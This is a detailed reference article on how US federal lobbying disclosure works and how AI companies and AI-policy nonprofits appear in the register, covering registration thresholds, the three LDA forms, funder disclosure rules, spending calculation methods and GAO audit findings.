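# Lobbying by AI Companies and by Advocacy Nonprofits: What Disclosure Records Show and How to Tell the Two Apart

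## The companies, nonprofits and lobbyists in the AI policy debate

Lobbying is the attempt to persuade public officials to adopt, change or drop a policy. Anyone in the United States may lobby, but people and organisations that do enough of it for pay must register and report under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), a 1995 federal law that Congress tightened in 2007. Artificial intelligence is now one of the most heavily lobbied subjects in the register. AI developers, chipmakers, record labels, scientific publishers and some nonprofits that campaign on AI policy all lobby on it. Companies and nonprofits file the same forms and hire from the same pool of lobbyists, so a reader who finds an unfamiliar name in the register often cannot tell whose interest it serves.

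Two filings signed on 20 January 2026, the deadline for reporting on the last quarter of 2025, show why it can be hard to tell a company's lobbying from a nonprofit's. One is the *Lobbying Report* (2026) of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a Washington nonprofit that describes its purpose as educating the public about advanced AI. The other is the *Lobbying Report* (2026) of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Both use the issue code SCI, for science and technology, and both list the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chipmakers serve American buyers before they export advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries. Both organizations lobbied the House and the Senate, and Anthropic also lobbied the White House and the Commerce Department. The Alliance used three lobbyists from its own staff and Anthropic used five, and each group included a former congressional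 aide.

A complete copy of the form, such as OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same quarter, shows what it leaves out. The form has lines for the registrant (whoever files), the client (whoever the lobbying is for), the bills or topics, the offices contacted, the lobbyists and their past government posts, foreign interests and criminal convictions. It has a single dollar figure, which in OpenAI's case was $890,000 for all three issue areas listed. It has no line for the filer's tax category, its donors in general, or whether the filer wanted a bill to pass or fail. The closest it has to a line about funders is one for affiliated organisations, which OpenAI left blank. That line has a narrow scope under the filing rules, which the next section sets out.

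The amount of detail in a filing doesn't distinguish companies from nonprofits either. The Alliance named seven bills, while OpenAI named none and wrote only "Artificial intelligence, copyright" for one issue area. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), another Washington nonprofit that campaigns on AI, was about as terse as OpenAI, with "responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies" as its main entry. The register includes a short description of each client, but the registrant writes it. In the record for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) is described as "an AI safety and research company that builds frontier AI systems" (frontier meaning the most capable of the day). The American Security Fund is described as a "nonprofit advocating for artificial intelligence safety and biosecurity". Both descriptions include the word "safety", so searching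 for it would not separate the company from the nonprofit.

### Direct lobbying, grassroots lobbying and election spending

Direct lobbying is contact with officials, plus the research and planning behind it. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). LDA reports cover this work at the federal level. States keep registers of their own: Riki Parikh, one of the three lobbyists in the Alliance's federal report, has also been on Virginia's list since 11 December 2025, as VPAP's *The Alliance for Secure AI Action* shows. (VPAP, the Virginia Public Access Project, republishes the state's records.)

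Grassroots lobbying means urging the public to press officials, for example with an advertisement that ends in a senator's phone number. Teaching people about AI counts only if it includes such an appeal. No federal register tracks grassroots lobbying separately. Some of the spending appears on Form 990, the annual return that most tax-exempt organisations must make public, and some is included in the lobbying totals of filers who use a tax-law definition.

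Election spending is money used to help elect or defeat candidates, and it is reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Companies and nonprofits both have political action committees (PACs) for this purpose. Anthropic formed one called AnthroPAC in April 2026. It gives to candidates of both parties and is funded by voluntary employee contributions of up to $5,000 per person a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation has ARI PAC (2026), which files the same type of FEC report.

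Much influence work falls outside these records. TurbineOne, a defence AI company, pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its AI messaging. The firm has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees do not appear in the register, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The article also mentions the millions that technology executives gave towards President Trump's reconstruction of the East Wing of the White House, donations that are neither lobbying nor election spending in the usual sense.

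### Who pays, who decides and who stands to gain

The table describes the usual arrangement for the main kinds of organisation in the debate, though individual groups depart from it. The numbers are categories in section 501(c) of the US tax code.

| Kind | Who pays | Who decides | Who stands to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Investors and customers | Its managers and board | Its owners |
| Outside lobbying firm | Its clients | The client sets the aim, the firm the tactics | The client from the policy, the firm from the fee |
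| Trade association, 501(c)(6) | Member companies, through dues | A board that usually represents the members | The members' industry |
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Donors, who can usually deduct their gifts from tax | Its own board | The public or a cause, by its stated purpose |
| Social welfare organisation, 501(c)(4) | Donors, whom it need not name in public | Its own board | A cause, by its stated purpose; sometimes the donors too |
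| Super PAC | Donors, whom it must name | Its organisers, independently of candidates | The candidates it backs, and donors whose policies those candidates favour |
| Ad hoc coalition | The convenor, or each member for itself | The convenor and the signatories | Differs from one signatory to the next |

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, by a count from the advocacy group Issue One that Fortune (2026) published. Anthropic and OpenAI had barely been present in Washington a few years earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in companies rather than building models, also has a stake in AI policy. Bloomberg Government reported that it paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than triple its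 2024 figure. Oprysko (2026) reported in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* that more than 100 clients hired AI lobbyists for the first time in early 2026.

Former officials lobby for both AI companies and nonprofits. Benjamin Merkel, a lobbyist for Anthropic in early 2026, was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025. In 2024 the lobbyists for the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation were a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and a former senior counselor at the White House budget office.

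Outside lobbying firms make companies and nonprofits even harder to tell apart because these firms work for whoever hires them. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* (2024) lists Lisa Kountoupes as a lobbyist, and the firm that bears her name, Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, registered as a lobbyist for Anthropic from December 2025. When a firm files, it is the registrant and the payer is the client, so a search of only the registrant column will miss the nonprofit or company behind the work. Allegiance Strategies (2026), for instance, reported $30,000 from the American Security Fund for the second quarter of 2026. The filing's list of issues still contained bills from 2023, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so such a list is a loose guide to what a lobbyist discussed in a given quarter.

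Trade associations let companies act together under another name. Chamber of Progress, a tech industry lobbying group, has OpenAI and Apple among its partner companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Other industries lobby on AI too. The Recording Industry Association of America, whose members want copyright protection against AI companies that train on their music, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, close to Nvidia's total in Bloomberg Government's count. It has as clear a commercial interest as any AI developer but wants the opposite result.

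Charities and social welfare organisations often come in pairs with nearly identical names, because tax law limits how much a charity may lobby but sets no such limit on a social welfare organisation. The Center for AI Safety is a charity, and its social welfare counterpart, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, has been in the federal lobbying register since September 2023. The Action Fund's tax return (Form 990), which Siviq republishes, gives two things the register does not: its mission and its total revenue, which was $3.58 million in 2024. The return does not name its donors.

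A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it works independently of candidates. AnthroPAC, which takes capped gifts from employees, is an ordinary PAC. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among the biggest funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government. The gifts are the couple's own, so an FEC record would list them under their names, not OpenAI's.

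Ad hoc coalitions leave the fewest records, since one may consist of only a letter and its signatures. In January 2026 Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, published its *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which urged Congress to override state AI laws for a limited time. The letter refers to its signatories as "this coalition", but that does not establish that they share a budget, a board or a reason for signing.

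### Control, commercial gain and disclosure

Arguments about whether a group is "really" an industry group tend to run three questions together. The rest of this reference keeps them apart.

- **Control:** who funds the group, and who can direct what it does? Funding and direction often go together, but a donor may give a lot and have no say.
- **Commercial gain:** would the funder's business make or save money if the group got the policy it wants?
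- **Disclosure:** how much of this does the group put on the public record, whether because the law requires it or by choice?

Whether a group discloses its donors, whether an AI company controls it, and whether its donors would profit are separate questions. Public First Action, a social welfare organisation that wants AI companies to be more transparent, passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors behind it, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. That is poor disclosure, and the article is right that it is at odds with the group's own cause. But it isn't evidence that an AI company controls the group or that its donors would profit. Leading the Future does have to name its donors, and one of them runs a company with a large stake in AI policy, so the case for commercial gain is easy to make. The list of contributions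 doesn't show whether that donor has any control over which candidates the group supports.

"Dark money" usually means political spending by groups that need not name their funders, so the term describes only disclosure. "Front group" is a much more serious accusation. It means an organisation that is presented as independent but is funded and directed by a sponsor it does not plainly disclose, so anyone who makes the accusation has to show both the control and the concealment. Commercial gain would be a motive, but it doesn't prove either one.

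The GAIN AI Act shows why commercial gain has to be considered separately. A company that buys advanced chips in bulk would benefit if American customers got them first. A campaigner might support the same bill only to slow China's progress in AI, and a philanthropist who paid for the campaign might or might not hold shares in a company that buys chips. The lobbying report would look the same in every case. Occasionally the issues listed in a report hint at a commercial interest. Anthropic's reports for 2026, for example, include government procurement and the Defense Department's acceptable use policy, which could both affect a supplier's sales. This isn't proof, since a nonprofit could lobby on military purchasing too.

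### What is in dispute in 2025 and 2026

Much of the debate is about what federal safety standards frontier model developers should meet and who should check that they do. According to Bloomberg Government, the Trump administration has withdrawn Biden-era safety restrictions and mostly left the sector alone. Anthropic's second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists AI standards and AI oversight alongside about a dozen bills, including two on military AI.

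A closely related issue is preemption, the question of whether federal law should override state law. A 2025 executive order tried to stop states from regulating AI, according to *Generative Influence* (2026), a report by Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours regulation. Supporters of preemption want one national framework. Americans for Prosperity argued in its letter that a temporary override would give Congress time to write one while existing laws stayed in force. The sides do not follow party lines neatly, since Republican-led Florida and Texas have their own AI frameworks, according to an early-2026 overview on JD Supra.

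The main child safety bills include the GUARD Act, which would keep AI companion chatbots away from minors, and the KIDS Act, a broader online safety package. Anthropic listed both in its second-quarter report, and the Alliance for Secure AI Action had already listed the GUARD Act in its January filing.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, bring energy companies, local residents and state governments into the debate. About a third of Americans think data centres do more harm than good to the environment, energy costs and local quality of life, according to a March 2026 Pew survey cited by Fortune. In Washington, the dispute is largely about power supply and building permits.

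Companies disagree about chip exports because export controls reduce chipmakers' sales but can leave more chips for American AI developers. The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat exports of advanced chips much like weapons sales, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in January 2026 with near-unanimous support from both parties, according to JD Supra. The bill appears in Anthropic's lobbying reports for the first and second quarters of 2026. Another export bill, the MATCH Act, appears in Anthropic's second-quarter report and in the one that Allegiance Strategies filed for the American Security Fund, a nonprofit.

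## What US law requires lobbyists to register and report

The LDA applies the same tests to everyone who lobbies the federal government, so chipmakers and charities register on the same terms and fill in the same three forms. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate receive the filings and check them for completeness. Their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) is the closest thing to a rulebook, but it doesn't have the force of law. The two officers can't prosecute anyone, and the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia handles enforcement.

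### Who counts as a lobbyist

The LDA defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid to work for a client or employer, makes more than one lobbying contact on that client's behalf, and spends at least 20 percent of the time worked for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period.

A conversation is a lobbying contact only if the other party is a covered official. In Congress, that means members and nearly all their staff. In the executive branch, it means the president and vice president, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, officials on the top five pay levels, generals and admirals, and Schedule C political appointees. Most career civil servants, including most senior ones, are not covered. A consultant could therefore spend months talking to the career staff who draft a technical standard for AI without making a lobbying contact.

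Some communications with covered officials don't count as lobbying contacts, such as a call to ask when a committee will meet or a report that an existing government contract requires. But the Clerk and Secretary also consider who is calling. In their example, a former chief of staff, now a lobbyist, phones the member of Congress she used to work for and asks only about the status of a bill. They presume her client will expect the call to be part of an effort to influence the member. By contrast, graduates who read survey questions to congressional staff and write down the answers are not making lobbying contacts.

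The 20 percent threshold applies to the hours a lobbyist works for a particular client, not the whole working week. ProMarket, an economics publication, mistakenly described the loophole as a matter of lobbyists having so many clients that none takes up a fifth of their time. A consultant who does three hours of work for a client, all of it lobbying, is at 100 percent. One who does 100 hours for a client, most of it legal advice or public relations, can lobby for 19 of them and stay under the threshold. Consultants who also sell the client other services therefore have the most room to lobby without reaching it. In-house staff give all their working time to one employer, so their threshold is about a day a week, and preparing for meetings counts towards it as well as attending them.

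### When an organisation has to register

An organisation with in-house lobbyists must register only if its lobbying expenses exceed $16,000 in a quarter, or if it expects them to. A lobbying firm must register for a client only if its lobbying income from that client exceeds $3,500 in a quarter, or if it expects it to. These thresholds rose on 1 January 2025 from $14,000 and $3,000, and the next adjustment for inflation is on 1 January 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* (2026).

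The $16,000 threshold applies to everything the organisation spends on lobbying, including the cost of people who aren't lobbyists. In one example from the Clerk and Secretary, a trade association spends $8,500 on a lobbyist and another $8,500 on a colleague who only supports him. The total is $17,000, so the association must register. Fees to an outside firm count too, so the association would also have to register if the two employees had cost $10,000 together and it had paid a firm $7,000.

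Registration is due within 45 days of the date an organisation hires or retains someone to make more than one lobbying contact, or the date that person makes a second contact, whichever comes first, provided the person also meets the 20 percent test. For example, if an employee spends a quarter of her time on a bill but contacts her local congressman only once, in June, her company doesn't have to register. If her boss tells her to follow up in August, the second contact makes her a lobbyist. Because of the 45-day limit, a firm that a client retains to lobby on 1 June may not appear on the register until mid-July.

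Most unpaid lobbying doesn't have to be registered or reported. The legal definition of a lobbyist excludes volunteers, and a firm that lobbies for a nonprofit free of charge earns no income from that work to count toward the registration threshold. These exemptions probably help nonprofits more often than companies.

Only a few rules depend on the filer's type of organisation. Charities and businesses may calculate their lobbying spending under tax-law definitions (Methods B and C) instead of the LDA's own (Method A). A social welfare organisation that lobbies may not receive federal grants, awards or loans. Churches are exempt for their own communications with officials, but an outside firm that lobbies for a church must still register if it meets the usual tests.

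### What the three forms contain

| Form | Who files | When | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD-1, registration | A firm, once for each client; an organisation with in-house lobbyists, once | Within 45 days | Client, lobbyists, affiliated organisations, foreign entities with a stake |
| LD-2, activity report | Every registrant, for each registration | 20 days after each quarter ends | Issue codes, specific issues and bill numbers, chambers and agencies contacted, active lobbyists, income or expenses |
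| LD-203, contribution report | Every registrant, and separately every listed lobbyist | 30 July and 30 January | Political contributions, payments for events that honour officials, a certificate of compliance with congressional gift rules |

Most news stories about lobbying rely on the LD-2 form. Its dollar figure is a good-faith estimate. Filers tick a box for anything under $5,000 and round larger sums to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000. The rounding is trivial for OpenAI, whose quarterly total was $890,000, but it can nearly double the apparent size of a small nonprofit's contract. Registrants also have to keep filing until they formally end the registration, even for quarters in which they did no lobbying, so a report with the "no activity" box ticked shows only that the registrant was still registered.

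The Clerk and Secretary expect more detail under "specific issues" than most filers give. If the lobbying concerned a bill, the registrant must give the bill's number, and the report should also make clear which part of the bill the client cared about. OpenAI's "Artificial intelligence, copyright" and the similarly broad entry from Americans for Responsible Innovation provide little of this detail. Neither is necessarily a breach, since lobbyists may discuss a subject without discussing a particular bill, but the vagueness limits what anyone can learn from either filing.

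The form identifies government bodies, not individual officials, so a report that lists the Senate could cover one meeting with a junior aide or fifty meetings with senators.

On the LD-203, filers list contributions totalling $200 or more to any one federal candidate, officeholder, leadership PAC (a fund that a politician uses to support other candidates) or party committee. They also list gifts to presidential libraries and inaugural committees, and money paid to organisations that an official controls. Filers must include contributions from political committees they set up or control, so Anthropic must report what AnthroPAC gives to candidates, and a nonprofit that controls a PAC must do the same. Super PACs are not among the listed recipients, but donations to them appear in the FEC's records. A lobbyist with nothing to report still has to file because the form includes a certificate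 about gifts.

Registrants report foreign interests on the LD-1, and on the LD-2 when those interests bear on the issues lobbied. They must name any foreign entity that owns at least 20 percent of the client, or that directs or finances the client's activities "in whole or major part". A foreign fund that held 5 percent of an AI company and played no part in running it would not appear. According to Inside Political Law's *Senate Advances Bills to Broaden Foreign Agent Disclosures in Lobbying Reports* (2026), the Senate has passed a bill that would make registrants name any foreign government or political party that helps to plan or direct their lobbying, whether or not it pays. The Senate passed nearly identical bills in the two previous Congresses, but they did not become law.

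All three forms are public. Since the end of July 2026, a single federal site has combined the search pages that the House and Senate used to run separately, according to State and Federal Communications' *New U.S. Federal Website Launches for LDA Report Searches* (2026).

### What a lobbyist's entry shows

Each lobbyist's name appears under the issue areas on which that person worked during the quarter. Next to the name is a space for "covered positions", which are certain government posts the person held in the 20 years before first lobbying for that client. Before the 2007 amendments, the period was two years. Registrants must also disclose lobbyists' convictions for bribery, fraud and similar offences. The reports do not include a lobbyist's pay, hours or current job title.

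Registrants have to list a lobbyist's past government posts only once for each client, on the registration or on the first quarterly report that includes the lobbyist. A blank space beside a name on a later quarterly report (LD-2) therefore doesn't mean that the person never worked in government. Readers can check the first filing that names the lobbyist for that client.

An in-house report lists only the organisation's own employees, because the law has each employer list its own lobbyists and outside lobbyists are employed by their firms. Suppose a company has three lobbyists on staff and hires two firms with four lobbyists each. The company's report will list three names, and the other eight will appear on the firms' reports, with the company as client. The company must still include the firms' fees in its own spending total.

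When one firm hires another, the second firm names the first as its client "on behalf of" whoever is ultimately paying or benefiting. The latest audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, included a filing with that wording in its sample (*2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, 2026). In it, Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, which also registered for Anthropic, listed its client as America's Health Insurance Plans on behalf of the Coalition Against Surprise Medical Billing. A search for only the first half of such an entry would miss the coalition.

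Lobbying reports don't name people who lobby without meeting the legal definition of a lobbyist, but they do include part of what an organisation spends on them. The Clerk and Secretary give the example of a defence contractor's chief executive who flies to Washington to talk to a Pentagon official about a contract. He spends far less than 20 percent of his time on lobbying, so he isn't a lobbyist and the company doesn't name him in its report. It must still count his plane ticket and a share of his salary. The same applies to the heads of AI companies and nonprofits, who may be the people senators listen to most.

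Tracking a lobbyist from one employer to another is harder than it should be. House and Senate staff are still rebuilding the filing system, and the project includes giving each lobbyist a unique identifier, according to the Office of the Clerk's *Assignment of Unique Identifiers for Reports Filed by Registered Lobbyists* (2026).

### When a funder has to appear

The line for affiliated organisations is the part of the form most relevant to who controls the lobbying. A registrant must name any organisation, other than the client, that both contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to the lobbying and "actively participates" in planning, supervising or controlling it.

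Active participation includes helping to choose the lobbyists, set priorities among bills or design the strategy. Giving money, paying dues, receiving updates, answering the occasional technical question and attending a general meeting are all passive. The Clerk and Secretary work through five cases of a member of an association or coalition:

| What the member pays | What the member does | Does it go on the form? |
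|---|---|---|
| $20,000 a year towards lobbying, as one of 20 members | Has an employee on the board of an association that exists largely to lobby | Yes |
| $20,000 a year towards lobbying, as one of 1,000 members | Has an employee on a board that only approves the lobbying budget, while a separate committee runs the work | No |
| $1,000 a month in dues | Helps to plan and supervise lobbying strategy | No |
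| $30,000 a month towards lobbying, as one of 100 members | Attends the annual meeting, passes on its list of priorities, answers lobbyists' questions | No |
| $50,000 to a coalition of ten | Has a vice president in the group that directs strategy | Yes |

A member can therefore contribute $360,000 a year to lobbying and submit a list of what it wants without being named on the form. A member that helps run the campaign but pays only $3,000 a quarter can also go unnamed.

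A registrant may also leave funders off its registration form if the client names them on its public website as members or contributors and the form gives the address of the web page. The registrant must still list any funder that controls the lobbying "in whole or in major part". The Clerk and Secretary treat about 20 percent of the control as a major part. The web page must name each funder but need not give the size of its contribution.

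Suppose an AI company gives an advocacy nonprofit $1 million for lobbying. The company won't be named on the disclosure form if it leaves the decisions to the nonprofit's staff, or if it takes a seat on a board that does no more than approve the lobbying budget. If it wants a say in which bills to fight, it can still stay off the form as long as the nonprofit names it on a supporters' page and its share of the control stays below about 20 percent. All of this is legal, and a charitable foundation funding the same nonprofit would have the same options. Rich individuals who give their own money seem to have even more room, since the rule refers to organisations.

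When a coalition hires lobbyists, the client is the coalition itself, and its members are listed only if they meet the affiliate test. If the coalition has no name, the registrant can make up an identifier and add "(Informal Coalition)".

A name on the affiliates line is good evidence that the organisation both paid and took part. An empty line, like the one in OpenAI's report, is weak evidence, because the filer may have no outside funders, or it may have funders that gave a lot but took no part, or that are named on a web page instead.

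### Influence work that stays off the register

The Clerk and Secretary give a clear example of lobbying that the law doesn't cover. Two lawyers at a firm work for the same client. Lawyer A spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying activities, including some lobbying contacts. Lawyer B spends 25 percent of his time for the client on lobbying activities but never contacts an official. Neither counts as a lobbyist, because A spends too little of her time on lobbying and B makes no contacts. The firm therefore doesn't have to register for the client, however much the client pays.

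If each lawyer worked 100 hours for the client, together they lobbied for 40 of 200 hours, or exactly 20 percent. One person who made the same contacts and spent the same share of their time lobbying would have been a lobbyist. Because the law applies the test to each person separately, a firm can avoid registering by having one person hold the meetings and another prepare for them. The client must still include the firm's lobbying fees in the total it reports if it has its own registered lobbyists. Otherwise, the public record will contain nothing about the firm's lobbying.

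ProMarket reports that people in the lobbying industry call the 20 percent rule the "Daschle exemption", after former Senate majority leader Tom Daschle. He became a "special policy adviser" at a law firm in 2005 but did not register as a lobbyist until 2016.

Two political scientists, Tim LaPira and Herschel Thomas, tried to count undisclosed lobbyists. They drew 367 names at random from the 31,967 in a commercial directory of Washington lobbyists for 2012, and students searched online for each person's background. According to the slides *Shadow Lobbyists*, 285 of the 367 were lobbyists in a broad sense, and the rest were mostly election professionals. Of the 285, 48 percent had reported lobbying that year, 18 percent had registered in the past but were inactive, and 34 percent were unregistered, so there was roughly one undisclosed lobbyist for every disclosed one. LaPira later estimated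 total lobbying spending at about $6.7 billion, compared with the $3.3 billion reported.

The headcount is more solid than the dollar figure, which assumes that an undisclosed lobbyist costs about as much as a disclosed one. But LaPira and Thomas counted anyone in the private sector who is paid to influence policy, a much wider group than the LDA's definition covers, so most of the people they found may well have been obeying the law. The data are also 14 years old and cover every subject from farming to defence, so they don't support a claim that AI companies, or AI nonprofits, have as many undisclosed lobbyists as disclosed ones.

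Some evidence suggests that stricter rules led some lobbyists to stop registering. The 2007 amendments required more frequent reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure* (2021), and added the contribution reports and audits. LaPira told ProMarket that lawyers then began advising clients to think harder about whether they reached the 20 percent threshold. The number of registered lobbyists fell from 14,822 in 2007 to 11,143 in 2016, while reported spending rose by almost 9 percent. LaPira also attributed part of the decline to the recession and a less active Congress. But nearly half of the lobbyists who went inactive in 2012 stayed with the same employer, according to Roll Call's *Lobbying Without a Trace* (2013). A later study, *Unregistered lobbyists, including former members of Congress, are a key resource*, found that lobbying firms'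 revenue rose by 10 to 20 percent when former congressional officials joined without registering, which suggests that these officials were involved in lobbying.

### How accurate the filings are, and who enforces the rules

GAO audits the register every year. For the latest audit, it randomly sampled 101 of the 71,497 LD-2s on file from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025 and interviewed the lobbyists responsible. It also compared 160 LD-203s with FEC data. Companies and nonprofits went through the same process. The sample included C3.AI, which sells AI software, and the National Audubon Society, a conservation charity. GAO doesn't give separate error rates for the two kinds of filer, so the audit doesn't show which kind reports more accurately.

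For an estimated 94 percent of LD-2s, lobbyists could produce documents to support the income or expenses they had reported. The share was 87 percent for issue codes, and between 80 and 84 percent for the chambers and agencies contacted and the lobbyists named. A missing document doesn't prove that a report was wrong, since the law doesn't require lobbyists to keep records.

Reporting was weakest on past government jobs. GAO estimated that 22 percent of LD-2s may have left out a covered position that the lobbyist should have disclosed, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points. The previous year's estimate, in GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025), was 21 percent. A count of former officials among AI lobbyists based only on the register will therefore probably be too low.

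Contribution reports had fewer problems, with an estimated 7 percent leaving out at least one contribution. Omissions were more common in reports that listed contributions (10 of the 80 sampled) than in those that listed none (4 of 80). All 14 filers amended their reports after GAO contacted them.

GAO was least able to verify disclosures of affiliated organisations, because no outside source exists to check them against and it had to rely on what lobbyists said. In interviews, four lobbyists in the sample said they worked with an affiliated organisation, and one of the four hadn't disclosed it. If a registrant leaves a funder off the form and doesn't mention it to the auditors, nobody is likely to notice.

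A knowing violation can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and a knowing and corrupt one up to five years in prison, but enforcement consists mostly of reminders. The Clerk or the Secretary writes to a registrant who has missed a report and, if no adequate answer comes within 60 days, refers the case to the US Attorney's Office, whose staff follow up by email, letter and phone. The office received 12,391 referrals for filing years 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 the missing report had been filed in about 46 percent of these cases. Many of the rest concern people who no longer lobby for the firm.

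The office took no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025. It has one full-time coordinator for this work, three part-time paralegals, and lawyers when it needs them. Its officials told GAO that this staffing was adequate. That may be true for pursuing late forms, which is the work the office does. But a referral begins when someone who has already registered fails to file a report, so referrals don't identify people who should have registered and never did. The law doesn't require GAO to look for those people either.

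## How the reported spending figure is calculated

The dollar figure on a quarterly report (LD-2) is a good-faith estimate, and the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate accept any reasonable system for calculating it. Two organisations can therefore spend the same amount in the same way and lawfully report very different sums.

The form has one line for income and another for expenses, and each filer completes only one. A lobbying firm reports its income from a client. An organisation with lobbyists on its staff reports its expenses, which cover much more. The $30,000 that Allegiance Strategies reported from the American Security Fund is one firm's fee, while OpenAI's $890,000 should cover the company's staff, overhead and outside firms together. A nonprofit or start-up that relies entirely on outside firms never files an expense total, so the hours its director spends preparing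 for meetings don't appear in the register. Its lobbying will look smaller than it is beside that of an organisation that reports expenses.

A firm's reported income also includes payments from any entity other than the client for lobbying on the client's behalf, according to the form's instructions, which appear in Anthropic's second-quarter *Lobbying Report*. If a donor paid a firm to lobby for a nonprofit, the register would therefore show a single sum beside the nonprofit's name, unless the donor also helped to run the work and so counted as an affiliated organisation.

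### What goes into an expense total

An organisation starts with pay and benefits for the hours its employees spend on lobbying activities. This includes employees who aren't lobbyists, such as a research assistant who writes the chief executive's talking points. It then adds overhead, travel and payments to outside firms, whether or not those firms have to register.

Work by state lobbyists can count too. In an example from the Clerk and Secretary, a company wants a bypass around a city, and its state and federal lobbyists write the strategy together. The company counts the state lobbyists' time on the strategy because it intends to use the strategy in federal lobbying. It also hires one firm to help produce the strategy and another to place advertisements urging residents to contact their representatives. Under the LDA's definition, the company must count what it pays for the strategy but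 not the media fees for the advertisements.

A company must ask each trade association it belongs to what share of its dues pays for lobbying, and add that share to its own total in the quarter when it pays. A company that pays a year's dues in January will report higher spending in the first quarter even if its own lobbying hasn't changed. The LD-2 has no separate line for dues, so a reader can't tell how much of a company's total went to its own lobbying and how much went to an association's.

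The Clerk and Secretary describe two ways to estimate lobbying spending. An organisation may ask its professional staff to track the share of their time they spend on lobbying, then apply the average to its budget. Or it may report the whole cost of its Washington office, plus any lobbying costs paid from elsewhere, such as fly-ins (trips that bring executives or supporters to the capital to meet officials). Suppose a Washington office costs $500,000 a quarter and its staff spend 60 percent of their time on lobbying. The first method gives $300,000 and the second gives $500,000, a much larger difference than rounding to the nearest $10,000 could cause.

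### Methods A, B and C

An organisation that reports expenses also ticks a box to show whether it used the LDA's definition of lobbying (Method A) or one of two tax-law definitions (Method B or C).

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any organisation that reports expenses | Charities that report their lobbying to the tax authorities under section 6033(b)(8) of the tax code | Businesses other than lobbying firms, and trade associations and other tax-exempt bodies that calculate their lobbying under section 162(e) |
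| Lobbying Congress on a bill | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Lobbying federal agencies on rules and other executive decisions | Counts if the official is a covered official | Does not count | Counts only for a short list of senior officials |
| Lobbying state legislatures | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| Grassroots lobbying on legislation | Does not count | Counts | Counts |

Social welfare organisations can use Method C if they calculate their lobbying under section 162(e). Otherwise they use Method A.

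Charities and many businesses already have to calculate their lobbying costs for tax purposes, and the LDA lets them report the same figure. The charity tax definition is used to measure how much a charity spends to influence legislation, and the business definition is used to identify lobbying costs that a business can't deduct from its taxable income. Both therefore cover lobbying of state as well as federal legislatures, and advertisements asking voters to contact a senator as well as direct approaches by the organisation. The LDA covers paid contacts with federal officials and the work behind them, so Method A leaves out state lobbying and appeals to the public.

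A filer that chooses Method B or C must report the whole tax total. The Clerk and Secretary acknowledge that the two sets of definitions don't match, but they forbid filers to subtract state and grassroots costs. A filer must keep the same method for a calendar year but may switch the following January. A jump in an organisation's spending between the fourth quarter and the first may therefore reflect a change of method, which the box checked on each report will show.

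The tax definitions cover fewer executive branch officials than the LDA does. Under section 162(e), contacts with the president, the vice president, White House staff, cabinet members and their immediate deputies count, as do contacts with the top two officials of each other agency in the Executive Office of the President. That list leaves out most of the under secretaries, assistant secretaries and Schedule C appointees whom the LDA covers. This matters for AI policy because an under secretary at the Commerce Department runs the bureau that controls chip exports. A chipmaker using Method A would have to include the cost of lobbying that official about an export rule, while one using Method C could generally leave it out. Method B covers only attempts to influence legislation, so a charity could press the same official about the same rule and report nothing for it.

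### The same spending under two methods

Methods B and C can be broader or narrower than Method A, so the clearest comparison uses a hypothetical organisation that works only on legislation and spends $1 million in a quarter.

| Spending | Amount | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own staff, lobbying Congress | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| An outside firm, lobbying Congress | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
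| Lobbying state legislatures | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Advertisements urging people to call Congress | $640,000 | $0 | $640,000 |
| **Reported total** | **$1,000,000** | **$300,000** | **$1,000,000** |

If a company did this work and used Method A, and a charity did exactly the same and used Method B, the charity would appear to have lobbied more than three times as much. The bias can also favour nonprofits. Method C would give a trade association the same $1 million as Method B, while a social welfare organisation that used Method A would report $300,000. (The trade association is the more realistic case, because a charity that spent this much on advertisements would run into the tax limits on its lobbying.)

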